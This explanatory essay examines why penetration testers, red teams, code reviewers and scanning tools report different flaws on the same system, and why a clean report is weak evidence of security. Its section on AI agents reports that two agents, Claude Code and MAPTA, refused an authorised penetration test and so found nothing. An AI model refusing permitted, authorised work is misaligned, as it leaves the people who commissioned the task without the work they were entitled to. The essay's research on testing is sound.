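# Variation between penetration testers and what a clean red-team report shows

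## What a penetration test report records and what it leaves out

A penetration test is an authorised attempt, limited in time and scope, to find and exploit security flaws in a computer system. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that lets someone do what the system's security rules forbid, such as reading another customer's records. The testers use the methods of real attackers, then give their client a report on the flaws they found.

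Clients use penetration test reports to decide what to repair and to judge how safe a system is. Different testers given the same system report different flaws, so a report reflects the tester's skill, tools and hours as well as the security of the target. This makes the report weaker evidence of safety, especially when it is clean, meaning that it lists no flaws, or none of the severity the testers were looking for. Developers of AI models face a similar problem when they hire people to make a model misbehave and those people fail.

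### Kinds of test and who orders them

Governments are large customers for penetration tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme in which approved companies test central government departments, other public bodies and the operators of critical national infrastructure. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines penetration testing as a way of gaining assurance in a system by trying to breach its security with an adversary's tools and techniques. US federal law requires agencies to test their security measures at least once a year, as Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) note in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a manual for the country's standards institute, NIST. Private companies buy tests too. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a short guide for software testers, compares a test to a financial audit.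 The organisation should be finding its own flaws day to day, and the outside testers check whether that routine works.

In *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve security professionals, almost all from Central Europe, and found that a typical penetration test takes one or two people five to ten days. A vulnerability assessment is cheaper and takes one person two to four days, most of it spent on automated checks of many machines for known weaknesses. Penetration testers examine a single target in more depth and also look for unpublished flaws.

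A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system or an AI model on behalf of those responsible for it. In conventional security, a red-team exercise has a mission, such as reaching one particular server, and the staff who defend the network do not know it is under way. According to Happe and Cito, a red team usually has three or four people and works for thirty days or more. The extra effort does not produce broader coverage, because red teamers want to complete the mission unnoticed. Scarfone and colleagues write that covert testers normally exploit the most basic flaws and do not try to identify every one. A red team that succeeds on its first route may therefore report few of the flaws in a system that has many.

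A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw, under rules set by the system's owner. Nobody has promised to examine any particular part of the system. Findings arrive separately and may stop coming, and there is no final report. In a code review, reviewers read the program's source code instead of attacking the running system. Happe and Cito's interviewees rarely did pure code reviews, because the cost is prohibitive, but they overwhelmingly wanted clients to give testers more inside information. This saves time, and they thought it could improve coverage.

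According to Scarfone and colleagues' manual, the final report of a penetration test describes the vulnerabilities that the testers identified, rates the risk and advises on repairs. All three concern the testers' successes. When testers try to trick employees into giving up passwords, the manual also recommends reporting the tactics that failed, and it would be useful if clients asked for this in other tests too. Testers should also log every command, with the time and the tool, but mainly so that the organisation can tell the testers' actions from a real intruder's.

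### How an engagement can lose a flaw

Some flaws go untested because the client and testers agree on a scope before testing starts. Staff at one British ministry, following the in-house guide *How to do penetration tests*, list the internet addresses, web pages and code repositories that the testers may attack. They also list the attacks they rule out, such as denial of service (overloading a system until it stops responding). A server that staff forget to list goes untested, however weak it is. Clients may also bar certain tools or restrict testing to certain hours. Scarfone and colleagues note that administrators who know a test is coming sometimes tighten their settings beforehand and restore the old ones afterwards, so the testers miss flaws that later return.

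The testers next map the target. They scan for machines and the services running on them, and they crawl through web applications to see what each page does. They are unlikely to attack anything they fail to map. A tester outside the organisation usually works through a firewall and learns far less from a scan than one inside, and a tester who must avoid notice has to scan slowly, which uses up paid days. Tools help, but Happe and Cito's interviewees complained that tools for the same job differ widely in what they cover and that usually none covers everything. Industrial plants are even harder to map because much of their equipment uses proprietary protocols. Testers must work out how a protocol works before they can look for flaws in it, and they often give up because they run out of time. According to Graham Turner in the trade outlet DIGIT, the NCSC has warned that testers without industrial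 expertise could overlook flaws specific to such systems.

After mapping the system, testers guess where the flaws are. Scanners help by comparing the software they find with databases of known vulnerabilities, but this doesn't reveal flaws that nobody has recorded. The other guesses depend on the tester. Happe and Cito's interviewees spoke of intuition, which they traced, when pressed, to earlier jobs, hacking competitions, articles they had just read and mistakes they used to make as programmers. One looked for vulnerabilities "that I have seen and exploited before". They were drawn to upload pages and anything written in the programming language PHP. The type of assignment narrows the guesses further. For example, a tester hired to check a company's internal Windows network looks for bad settings and would not spend days hunting for an unknown flaw in Windows itself.

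Happe and Cito warn that testers may keep finding flaws in the areas they favour while missing many others in areas they have always ignored, and that they could not tell this from their own results. This seems a plausible reason why two competent testers would report different flaws, although interviews can only suggest it. Measuring the disagreement requires several professionals to test the same target.

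Testers then try out their guesses, but they can fail to confirm a correct one. Suppose a tester logs in as one user, requests another user's data, and instead of a refusal receives a page of data that could belong to either. Or a malicious input produces an error message, which might point to a flaw, a filter that caught the attack, or a harmless bug. In one technique for attacking databases, the tester sends a command that should delay the reply, and if the delay appears, the database has executed the command. Irregular response times can hide the delay. The client could settle many of these cases, but testers ask few questions because the answers take too long. Testers' attention also fades. At least one of Happe and Cito's interviewees found web testing so monotonous that motivation dropped after three or four days, before the end of a typical test.

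Testers also hold back attacks that might damage a working system. A real attacker has no such worry and no deadline.

Automated tools raise many false alarms, so when testers write the report at the end of a test, they check the findings and leave out any they cannot confirm. As a result, the client never learns about real flaws that the tester could not reproduce.

### A table of flaws and testers

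We can picture this as a table with a row for each flaw in the system and a column for each tester. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds a detection probability, $p_{ij}$, which is the chance that tester $j$ finds flaw $i$ with given tools and time.

In an invented example, a clinic's online booking system has five flaws, and the clinic hires three testers who work separately. Tester A specialises in web applications and has ten days. Tester B relies on a scanner and has three days. Tester C mostly tests office networks and has five days. The word "found" marks the flaws each tester caught.

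| Flaw | Tester A | Tester B | Tester C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The search box passes commands to the database | 0.9, found | 0.8, found | 0.5 |
| 2. A patient can open another patient's record by changing a number in the web address | 0.7, found | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3. The upload page accepts a program in place of a photo | 0.6 | 0.3, found | 0.2 |
| 4. Two requests sent at the same instant bypass a permission check | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
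| 5. An old server, missing from the agreed scope, still has its factory password | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B report two flaws each. Both found flaw 1, which is their overlap, meaning the flaws that two or more testers found independently. Together they report three of the five flaws. C's report is clean, but C was not necessarily careless. If finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding another, a tester with C's probabilities would find nothing about 29% of the time.

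If the clinic had hired only C, it would have received a single column with no successes and seen neither the rows nor the probabilities. Buying all three reports would have been much better, but the clinic would still have counted only three flaws and had no direct sign of the other two.

The table simplifies a lot. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and people can disagree about what counts as one flaw, such as when the same mistake appears on ten pages. The probabilities also affect each other. Scarfone and colleagues stress that testers use the access they gain from one flaw to look for the next, so a tester who misses the first flaw can miss a whole chain. If A breaks into the database through the search box, A's chance of finding something further inside may jump.

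### Three readings of a clean report

The system may have no flaws, in which case the table has no rows. It may have flaws that the tester had a real chance of finding but missed, as C missed flaw 1 despite having about an even chance of finding it. Or it may have flaws where nobody looked, like the one on the old server, which the tester had no chance of finding.

C's clean report looks the same to the clinic in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More days or a second tester will help with flaws that the first tester missed, but adding testers won't get the old server tested if the scope stays the same. The two kinds of failure can also occur together, as they do here, and in practice the line between them is not always clear. A page that a tester glanced at for a minute was in scope but not properly examined.

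A record of what the testers examined, and how, would help the client tell these cases apart. The security researcher Matt Bishop, in an article on how to interpret penetration tests, argues that neither testers nor their sponsors should treat a failure to find flaws as proof that a system is secure. On this view, testers can say at most that the specific flaws they looked for and did not find are absent. Even that claim is slightly too strong, because it holds only where the detection probability is close to 1. C, for example, looked for database flaws in the search box and missed the one that was there. A detection probability close to 1 is a reasonable assumption for a simple check of a software version, but much less so for a subtle error in permissions.

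The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already made the underlying point about ordinary software testing at a NATO conference near Rome in October 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Buxton and Randell (1970) printed the remark in *Software Engineering Techniques*, their report of the discussions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts that Dijkstra later acknowledged an exception, which is that a tester can try every input to a function if the set of possible inputs is finite. The exception doesn't help with whole computers, since Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, estimated that trying every possible program on any substantial machine would take longer than the sun will last. Dijkstra's remark is about proof and doesn't address how much a clean test should raise anyone's confidence short of certainty, which depends on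 the probabilities in the table.

Schell, a US Air Force officer, had served on a "tiger team", one of the authorized groups that attacked military computers in the 1970s. In every evaluation Schell took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. Schell thought the greater danger would come later, once people could plausibly argue that a computer was secure because tiger teams had failed to break in. In Schell's experience, new penetrators tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could.

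## Ten professionals on one university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid several professionals to separately attack the computer science network of a large research university. They mainly wanted to compare AI programs with people, but they also published every tester's findings, which makes their study the best direct measurement of how much professionals differ in what they find on the same live system.

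### How the researchers set up the test

The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, which are blocks of neighbouring network addresses. Seven subnets were open to the internet, and the testers reached the other five through a private connection. The university already scanned its machines for known vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for fixing them. The researchers did not add or remove any machines for the test.

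The researchers hired ten professionals for a flat fee of $2,000 each. Seven of the ten had discovered flaws in published software, and one of these seven ran a penetration testing firm. Each tester got the same kind of remote computer with standard hacking tools, a student-level account on the network, the same written instructions and the same report template. They were asked to work at least ten hours within four days of access. University staff helped check the 71 reports submitted, of which one was invalid and one was a duplicate.

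The testers all had the same scope, starting access and time allowance, which removes some of the usual reasons two reports differ. Most of the remaining variation should therefore come from the testers themselves, including their luck.

### What each tester found

Together, the ten testers found 49 distinct valid flaws. The table uses Lin and colleagues' labels for the testers, P1 to P10. Critical flaws are those in the highest severity class, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a machine.

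| Tester | Valid flaws | Share of the 49 | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 | 27% | 1 |
| P4 | 13 | 27% | 6 |
| P2 | 8 | 16% | 4 |
| P3 | 7 | 14% | 3 |
| P5 | 7 | 14% | 4 |
| P10 | 6 | 12% | 1 |
| P9 | 5 | 10% | 2 |
| P8 | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| P6 | 3 | 6% | 2 |
| P7 | 3 | 6% | 1 |

The ten testers made 69 valid findings covering 49 distinct flaws, so an average of 1.4 testers found each flaw. The average tester found 6.9 flaws, or 14% of the known total, and the best two found 27%. These percentages overstate the testers' coverage because the known total leaves out any flaws that all ten missed. A later section covers how to estimate those.

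Most of the testers found the same two flaws. Eight of the ten took over a Windows computer through a TinyPilot (a small device for operating a computer remotely) that had no password. Six got into an iDRAC, the remote-management controller in Dell servers. These two flaws account for about 14 of the 69 findings, leaving about 55 for the other 47 flaws. More than one tester can have found at most eight or so of those 47, so roughly forty of the 49 flaws appeared in only one person's report. On average, a pair of testers had only a little more than one flaw in common, usually the TinyPilot or the iDRAC.

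P1 and P4 each found 13 flaws, and their lists have no title in common. Both reported problems with iDRAC controllers, but P1 logged in with the factory password, while P4 reported three outdated versions with known vulnerabilities. Both also reported problems with WordPress, a program for running websites. P1 found a site that revealed its users' names, and P4 found two sites with outdated add-ons. If all these entries describe different flaws, the pair found 26 of the 49 between them. They then overlapped less than chance would predict, since two random draws of 13 from the 49 would share three or four flaws on average.

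That is one pair out of 45, but the titles suggest a reason. Nine of P4's 13 entries concern outdated software. P1's entries include problems with file permissions, web scripts, a printing service and weak encryption, and Lin and colleagues scored P1's entries about three times as high as P4's for technical difficulty. The two testers seem to have had different habits, which fits Happe and Cito's warning about testers who stick to the areas they favour.

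Lin and colleagues measured active time by tracking when each person was typing and found that it did not correlate with success, although with ten people they could have detected only a strong correlation. Some testers started a scan and came back later for the results, while others investigated by hand as the scan ran. The top performers checked what their tools reported, while the weaker ones trusted the tools too much and missed openings. Skill probably explains part of the spread. The four who rated their own hacking ability at 8 out of 10 found between 5 and 13 flaws, and the other six found between 3 and 7. However, the owner of the testing firm was in the higher-rated group and found only five.

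Testers missed some vulnerabilities for reasons that had little to do with skill. P2, one of the strongest testers, noted a vulnerable directory server (a machine that holds records of users and computers) but never went back to it, though other testers reported it. A client reading only P2's report would not have learned that a tester had noticed this server.

### Agreement on the verdict

All ten testers found at least one critical flaw, though the sets of flaws they found differed. Hiring any one of them would have shown the university that an attacker could take control of some of its machines.

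A manager deciding whether the network needs more money for security wants the verdict, and one tester would have been enough to reach it on this network. The staff who repair the flaws need the list, which one tester could not come close to completing. If the buyer had hired only P1 and the staff had repaired all 13 flaws P1 found, P4's 13 would apparently have remained, six of them critical. If P1 had then returned for a retest, the second report might well have been clean.

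The agreement on the verdict also depended on very few flaws. Judging by the titles and severity scores, every tester's list includes a critical flaw in a TinyPilot or an iDRAC. If the university had fixed those devices a week before the test, at least five of the ten testers (P1, P6, P7, P9 and P10) would have had no critical flaw to report. Others would still have had one, such as P2, who found that an attacker could make the department's login page reveal users' passwords.

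This thought experiment probably exaggerates the split, since testers who couldn't get into the easy devices would have spent the time elsewhere and might have found something else. Still, I expect testers to agree on the verdict when a target has a few severe flaws that are easy to find, and to agree much less once the owner has fixed them.

### The AI agents

Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on the same network. An agent here is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with software that lets it run commands and work through a long task without help. The researchers built one of these agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns jobs to sub-agents and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours. The scores below combine the severity and technical difficulty of the findings. The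 professionals scored between 25 and 111 on the same scale.

| Software | Model | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mix of models from three companies | 11 | 9 | 95 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 39 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 24 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | none |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | none |
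| Incalmo | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | none |

These 2025 agents ran on models that their developers have since replaced with stronger ones, so their ranking against people is out of date. The variation in results between set-ups is still useful. ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals with a mix of models, and five with GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 outscored two inside Codex and none inside CyAgent. Codex also stopped after less than 20 minutes, although it had hours left.

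Most of this would not have shown up on an ordinary benchmark. GPT-5 solved 49% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench with ARTEMIS and 46% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the live network, it scored 53 with ARTEMIS and 19 with CyAgent.

A clean report can mean very little. Three agents had no findings because they never properly tested anything. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while mapping the network. ARTEMIS ran on the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA and never refused, so the refusals depended on the surrounding software and instructions.

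People and agents also missed different things. One old Dell server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its login page, and the professionals gave up on it. Both versions of ARTEMIS worked from the command line, set their tool to ignore the bad certificate, and got in. But ARTEMIS missed the TinyPilot flaw that eight people had found, because it struggled with tasks that needed a mouse and a screen. It reported two lesser problems with the TinyPilot and moved on.

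Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, ranging from detailed descriptions to just the name of the machine. It found each flaw at least once, and the researchers concluded that ARTEMIS had trouble recognising where a flaw might be, but much less trouble exploiting it. If so, its failure to find these flaws in the main test was weak evidence that it couldn't exploit them.

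The agents' findings also show that the ten professionals did not find every security problem on the network. ARTEMIS reported a file server that anyone could log in to and that was already hosting malware, and none of the professionals listed anything like it.

### How far the result carries over

Ten hours spread over 8,000 machines is about four and a half seconds per machine, so two testers could easily have spent most of their time in different parts of the network. A typical penetration test has more time and a smaller target, and both should raise the overlap. The 14% figure is therefore probably too low for a typical job, though I don't think anyone can say by how much.

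The count also depends on what the researchers treated as one flaw. P4's report split the TinyPilot problem into two entries and listed each outdated version of iDRAC separately. Merging such entries would make the testers look more alike. Timing may matter too, because university staff were patching the flaws the testers found. If they patched any before the last tester finished, later testers lost the chance to find them.

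The defenders knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. That made the testers' work easier and probably increased the number of findings, but it could have either increased or reduced the overlap. Lin and colleagues say that the sample of ten was too small for proper statistical tests, and a different ten people could easily have produced a different average.

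*The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, an analysis of the testing industry by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, argues that clients get inconsistent services because of problems at the beginning and end of engagements. Lin and colleagues removed much of this inconsistency by giving everyone the same scope and report template. A client who hires two firms in the normal way may therefore see differences that the university study couldn't show.

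### Other comparisons

Very few other studies compare several testers on one target. Lin and colleagues' study appears to be the only one in which several professionals separately tested the same live network and the researchers published everyone's findings. I know of no published comparison of competing firms testing the same live network. This is not very surprising, since a client would have to pay ten times for what it hopes is the same service, and owners rarely want their flaws published.

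The nearest older case is *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993), in which 13 students attacked a university network of 22 workstations while other people were using it. Nine students restarted a workstation in a mode that gave them full control of it, and seven of the nine went on to take over the central server. Six students tried a password-guessing program. Only a few students used each of the other methods, and just one managed to capture passwords by recording what people typed, including the system owner's password. Here too, many attackers used the same easy method and few used each of the others. Some students stopped once they controlled the server, which would have hidden any further differences between them.

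Reviews of Ohio's voting systems show the same combination of a shared verdict and very different lists of vulnerabilities. Ohio commissioned a review in 2007, after other teams had already examined much of the same equipment. In *Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems*, Butler, Enck and colleagues report that their team broadly agreed with the earlier reviewers that the systems were critically flawed. But in nine weeks they doubled the number of publicly known vulnerabilities in the Premier system and found more than 25 new ones in the Hart system. This was not a repeat under equal conditions, because they had the source code, the earlier reports to build on and some equipment that nobody had reviewed before.

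Testers can agree much more when the target is small. In *StealthCup* (2025), a hacking contest for evaluating intrusion alarms, the teams attacked identical copies of a network and exploited the same vulnerabilities. They differed in their tools and in how often they set off the alarms. The organisers had designed the network for the contest, so it presumably had few other ways in.

Comparisons of AI testing products are easier to arrange. In spring 2026 the security consultancy Doyensec ran two commercial products, Aikido and XBOW, on the same two web applications. Carettoni and Trummer, in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, confirmed 49 findings from Aikido and 31 from XBOW, and only seven were clearly the same. Both products found the same critical flaw in Photoview, a photo gallery. In Fider, a site for collecting user feedback, Aikido found a critical flaw that let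 a stranger take over accounts, but XBOW reported nothing critical.

This comparison calls for caution. Aikido paid for it. The researchers had time for only a quick look at the overlap and suspected they had missed some matches. XBOW could use only one account, and the researchers had to exclude some of Fider's pages from XBOW's test to keep the application working.

Unlike a person, a program can repeat a test with no memory of its last attempt. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) describes repeated runs of several AI testing agents on the same targets. The combined runs of an agent called Strix found substantially more of the known flaws than a typical single run. With some other set-ups, repetition mostly added false alarms. At least for agents like Strix, two reports can differ even when the tester, the tools and the target are the same. Some of the spread among the ten professionals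 may also have been luck, but we can't tell how much because each made only one attempt.

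## Reviewers and tools tried on known flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws on the university network all ten professionals missed. Researchers can count misses properly when they know the flaws beforehand, usually because they planted them. But test targets like these are less realistic, since they tend to be small and contain only flaws that somebody has already thought of.

In one such experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to read the source code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. All seven belonged to three well-known types. SQL injection lets an attacker pass commands to a database through an ordinary input such as a search box. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, and cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

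None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Perhaps some worked harder and wrote more down. Or perhaps reviewers differ in how sure they want to be before they report a flaw. If so, a short report may come from a cautious reviewer rather than a secure program, and a client who complains about every false alarm could end up with fewer real findings too.

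### Seven cheap tests of one login form

Planted flaws can also show what penetration testers miss. In *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, an experimenter describes hiring seven freelance penetration testers from an online marketplace to attack a login form with two planted flaws, either of which let a stranger in.

One flaw was a misspelled header. The server sent every visitor a cookie (a small token that a browser stores and sends back) that gave administrator access, but the misspelling made browsers ignore it. A tester who read the server's raw reply could set the cookie by hand. The other flaw was a password written into the program. It matched a string that testers routinely type to check for SQL injection, so the form appeared to have an injection flaw. To find the real cause, a tester had to work out a deliberately confusing database query in the server's reply. The experimenter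 intended both flaws to be easy to find by hand but out of reach for someone who relied only on automated tools.

| Fee | Background the tester claimed | Misspelled header | Password in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Ethical hacking certificate | Missed | Missed |
| $30 | Computer science degree and ethical hacking course | Missed | Missed |
| $35 | Not stated | Missed | Missed |
| $40 | OSCP certificate, nine years' experience | Missed | Found, but reported as SQL injection |
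| $50 | Computer science degree and several certificates | Missed | Missed |
| $100 | More than 20 years' experience | Missed | Missed |
| $400 | OSCP certificate, more than seven years' experience | Found | Missed |

Two testers found one flaw each and five found neither. The $40 tester's misdiagnosis could have led a developer to try to fix an injection flaw and leave the password in place.

The six written reports (the $400 tester did not have to write one) contained scanner output, a load test and a cross-site scripting problem with an inflated severity rating. Two testers believed they had broken into the server, but they had logged in to a honeypot, a decoy that records what intruders do. A buyer could easily take a report like this as evidence of a thorough search, although most of these testers had found neither of the flaws that mattered.

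This was one person's small test of very cheap services, so it can't show how often professional testers miss flaws. The experimenter puts the usual price of a penetration test between $1,000 and more than $100,000. The flaws were also more like puzzles than ordinary programming mistakes. But all seven freelancers had overwhelmingly positive reviews on the marketplace, which suggests that buyers there could not tell a good test from a bad one.

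### Attention

Reviewers may miss a flaw because they are looking for something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this by asking 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's private details to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly.

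Each reviewer received one of four sets of instructions, chosen at random:

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code as usual | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 19 | 28 |

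Braz and colleagues report that reviewers who looked for security problems were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it. The 33 reviewers in the first row had two chances each to find a flaw, and they found 8 of 66 (12%). Those in the second row found 44 of 82 (54%). The odds rose about eightfold, but the probability rose a little over fourfold, which is still a very large effect for one sentence of instructions.

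Many reviewers returned clean reports on code that was certainly flawed. Of the 33 who reviewed the code as usual, 25 found neither flaw, as did 33 of the 117 who knew to look for security problems. If the two misses were independent, about 24 of the 117 would have missed both. The excess suggests that some reviewers were weaker on both flaws, like a tester in the clinic example whose whole column of probabilities is low.

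Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement, even though both included items that pointed to the planted flaws. But with groups of about 40, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Some participants also ignored their checklist or read it only after finishing the review. A checklist therefore probably adds much less than the instruction to look for security problems, but it may still add something.

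Penetration testers always know that the job is about security, so a buyer shouldn't expect a similar gain from reminding them. The result matters more to organisations that count ordinary code review as a security check. One reviewer who missed the MD5 flaw had assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment". If the people doing that assessment assume that the reviewers have covered the basics, nobody will check for basic flaws.

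Time seems to matter for some flaws and not others. Reviewers who spent longer on the code were more likely to find the log flaw, and those who reported longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither made a clear difference for MD5, probably because spotting it depends on recognising the name, while finding the log flaw requires following the data to see where it ends up. Finding the log flaw could also have made reviews longer, since writing up a finding takes a few minutes.

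### Knowledge

An earlier experiment helps separate lack of attention from lack of knowledge. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people code that let employees buy extra days of holiday. For 80 of them, the code contained a textbook SQL injection flaw. For the other 66, it accepted negative numbers, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying. Both flaws come from trusting whatever the user types in.

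In an ordinary review, 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) whose code had the injection flaw found it, but only 14 of the 66 reviewers (21%) whose code lacked a check on negative numbers noticed. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the injection flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw did, so 60 of the 146 reviewers never found the flaw in their code.

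Nearly half of the people who missed the injection flaw found it after being warned that there was something to find. The warning helped much less with the negative-number flaw, and eight of the people who missed that flaw said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. No group took a second look without a warning, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra time. But extra time would not explain why the second look helped so much more with the injection flaw.

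Braz and colleagues attribute the gap to familiarity with the attack pattern. Developers meet SQL injection in textbooks and even in jokes, whereas no well-known story involves a negative number of holidays. Many reviewers explained what they noticed in a similar way. In the later experiment, the only person who found the log flaw without a prompt worked at a bank that regularly emailed its staff about card numbers turning up in logs. Another reviewer, who had a checklist, looked at the choice of MD5 and judged it a good one. The checklist could point to the right line of code, but the reviewer still needed to know that MD5 is insecure.

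Years of experience did not significantly predict success in either experiment after the researchers controlled for other factors. In the holiday experiment, people did better if they often reviewed code or habitually thought about security while programming. The habit of thinking about security also predicted finding the log flaw, but not the MD5 flaw. People reported these habits themselves, and how the review had just gone may have influenced their answers, but the findings fit the result from the 30 hired developers.

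A tester can also know about attacks without knowing the system under attack. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), teams of students compared ways of searching for flaws, and four of the twelve teams commented on how much testing by hand depends on familiarity with the application. Elder and colleagues note that Votipka and colleagues' 2018 research on how people discover vulnerabilities highlighted similar kinds of expertise. A tester who has never seen a hospital's software may not realise that a receptionist shouldn't be able to open a certain page, and so would have no reason to report it.

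### Method

The students' comments came from a much larger study, in which Elder and colleagues compared four techniques for finding flaws in OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. In exploratory testing, people attacked the running system by hand and made up their tests as they went. In systematic testing, they followed 131 test cases written in advance from a published security standard. Scanners attacked the running system automatically, and code analysers searched the source code for suspicious patterns.

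Nobody knew beforehand how many flaws OpenMRS had. But a flaw that one technique found counts as a known miss for any of the other three that could have found it but didn't.

| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing by hand | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Systematic testing by hand | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Automated scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 |
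| Code analysers | 823 | 142 | 822 |

The four techniques found 1,033 different flaws. Only 30 of these turned up under more than one technique, and only one, an error page that revealed too much about the system, turned up under all four. Overlap was also low among the more severe flaws, where the four techniques made 356 findings covering 329 different flaws.

Each technique also had its own strengths. Exploratory testers found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws (which here include cross-site scripting). Systematic testers found 13 of the 17 flaws in how the system identified its users, more than anyone else, and only they found flaws in all nine of the study's categories. This fits the idea that testers who improvise keep going where they are succeeding, while those following a written plan have to move on.

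Some of the disagreement comes from how flaws were counted. The code analysers reported 233 functions that did not properly restrict incoming requests, while the scanners reported a similar weakness once, for the application as a whole. A client would probably regard these as the same problem. The comparison also doesn't separate method from headcount, because 62 students did the exploratory testing and a small research team did most of the rest. Together the students found the 185 flaws, an average of about three each, and one exploratory tester working alone would have found far fewer.

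In a separate measurement, student teams recorded how long each technique took on parts of the system. On average, exploratory testing found 2.2 flaws an hour, code analysers 1.2, systematic testing 0.7 and scanners 0.55. Exploratory testing did less well about a decade earlier, when Austin and colleagues tried the same techniques on smaller medical systems in the study that Elder and colleagues set out to replicate. One person spent 15 hours on exploratory testing of a system called Tolven and found nothing.

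That clean report was badly misleading, because a scanner found 22 vulnerabilities in the same system, although Elder and colleagues suspect that the older study counted some flaws more than once. On another system, PatientOS, one person found a single flaw in 14 hours of exploratory testing. The technique that did best on severe flaws in OpenMRS had therefore found almost nothing when two testers each used it alone. The people, the systems and the counting rules all differed, so nobody can say which explains the reversal, but a buyer can't rely on one method being the best everywhere.

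### Tools

The flaws found by two tools of the same type can overlap almost as little as those found by two different techniques. Elder and colleagues ran two code analysers, the open-source SonarQube and an unnamed commercial product, on OpenMRS. SonarQube found 598 flaws and the commercial tool found 235, with only ten in common. Two scanners found 12 and 13 flaws, with two in common. The findings of Aikido and XBOW, the two AI testing products, had similarly little overlap.

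The two code analysers also produced different results for injection flaws. The commercial tool found 58, 24 of them more severe, while SonarQube found none. A team that relied on SonarQube would have had hundreds of other problems to work through, but no warning of one of the most dangerous types of flaw.

These tools work from rules their developers wrote, and if no rule covers a flaw, running the tool again won't find it. In a 2010 comparison of eleven scanners by Doupé and colleagues, which Elder and colleagues summarise, the scanners found some types of vulnerability reliably but not others. Buying a second scanner is therefore useful where its rules differ from the first's, but close to useless for a type of flaw that neither can recognise.

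Rules can also produce so many false alarms that testers miss real findings. One of the scanners run on OpenMRS raised 2,862 alerts, of which 265 were genuine, and those 265 came from 13 separate flaws. A single rule, meant to detect access to files outside the permitted folders, caused 2,484 of the 2,597 false alarms. Without that rule's alerts, 69% of the alerts would have been genuine instead of 9%. A tester with three days might never reach the real alerts, or might switch the tool off. Two testers who run the same product can therefore write different reports because one of them spent an hour adjusting the settings.

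Scanners also need to reach a page before they can test it. Elder and colleagues gave theirs a handful of recorded sessions to start from, and one scanner followed links to find more of the application. They acknowledge that the scanners might have found more flaws with more starting points. They gave the tools time and equipment that many testers lack. Both code analysers and one of the scanners each took more than 20 hours to apply thoroughly, which is longer than some testers spend on a whole assignment.

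### What a buyer can control

Method is the easiest of these causes for a buyer to control. A buyer can order a code analysis as well as a manual attack, and can ask testers to spend part of their time on a written set of test cases. An organisation testing OpenMRS would have missed 157 flaws if it had left out exploratory testing, and four if it had left out only the least productive tool. Elder and colleagues conclude that an organisation that wants to find every vulnerability should use as many techniques as its resources allow. Few organisations have the resources to use many. The comparison by Elder and colleagues took four graduate students the equivalent of eleven months full-time plus twenty months part-time in total, including checking and counting the findings.

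Buyers can influence what reviewers look for through the instructions, most of all by telling developers who review code that security is part of the task. They can also pay for more hours and ask which tools the tester will run and with what settings. A client who knows how SonarQube did on OpenMRS, for example, would give little weight to a clean result for injection from that tool.

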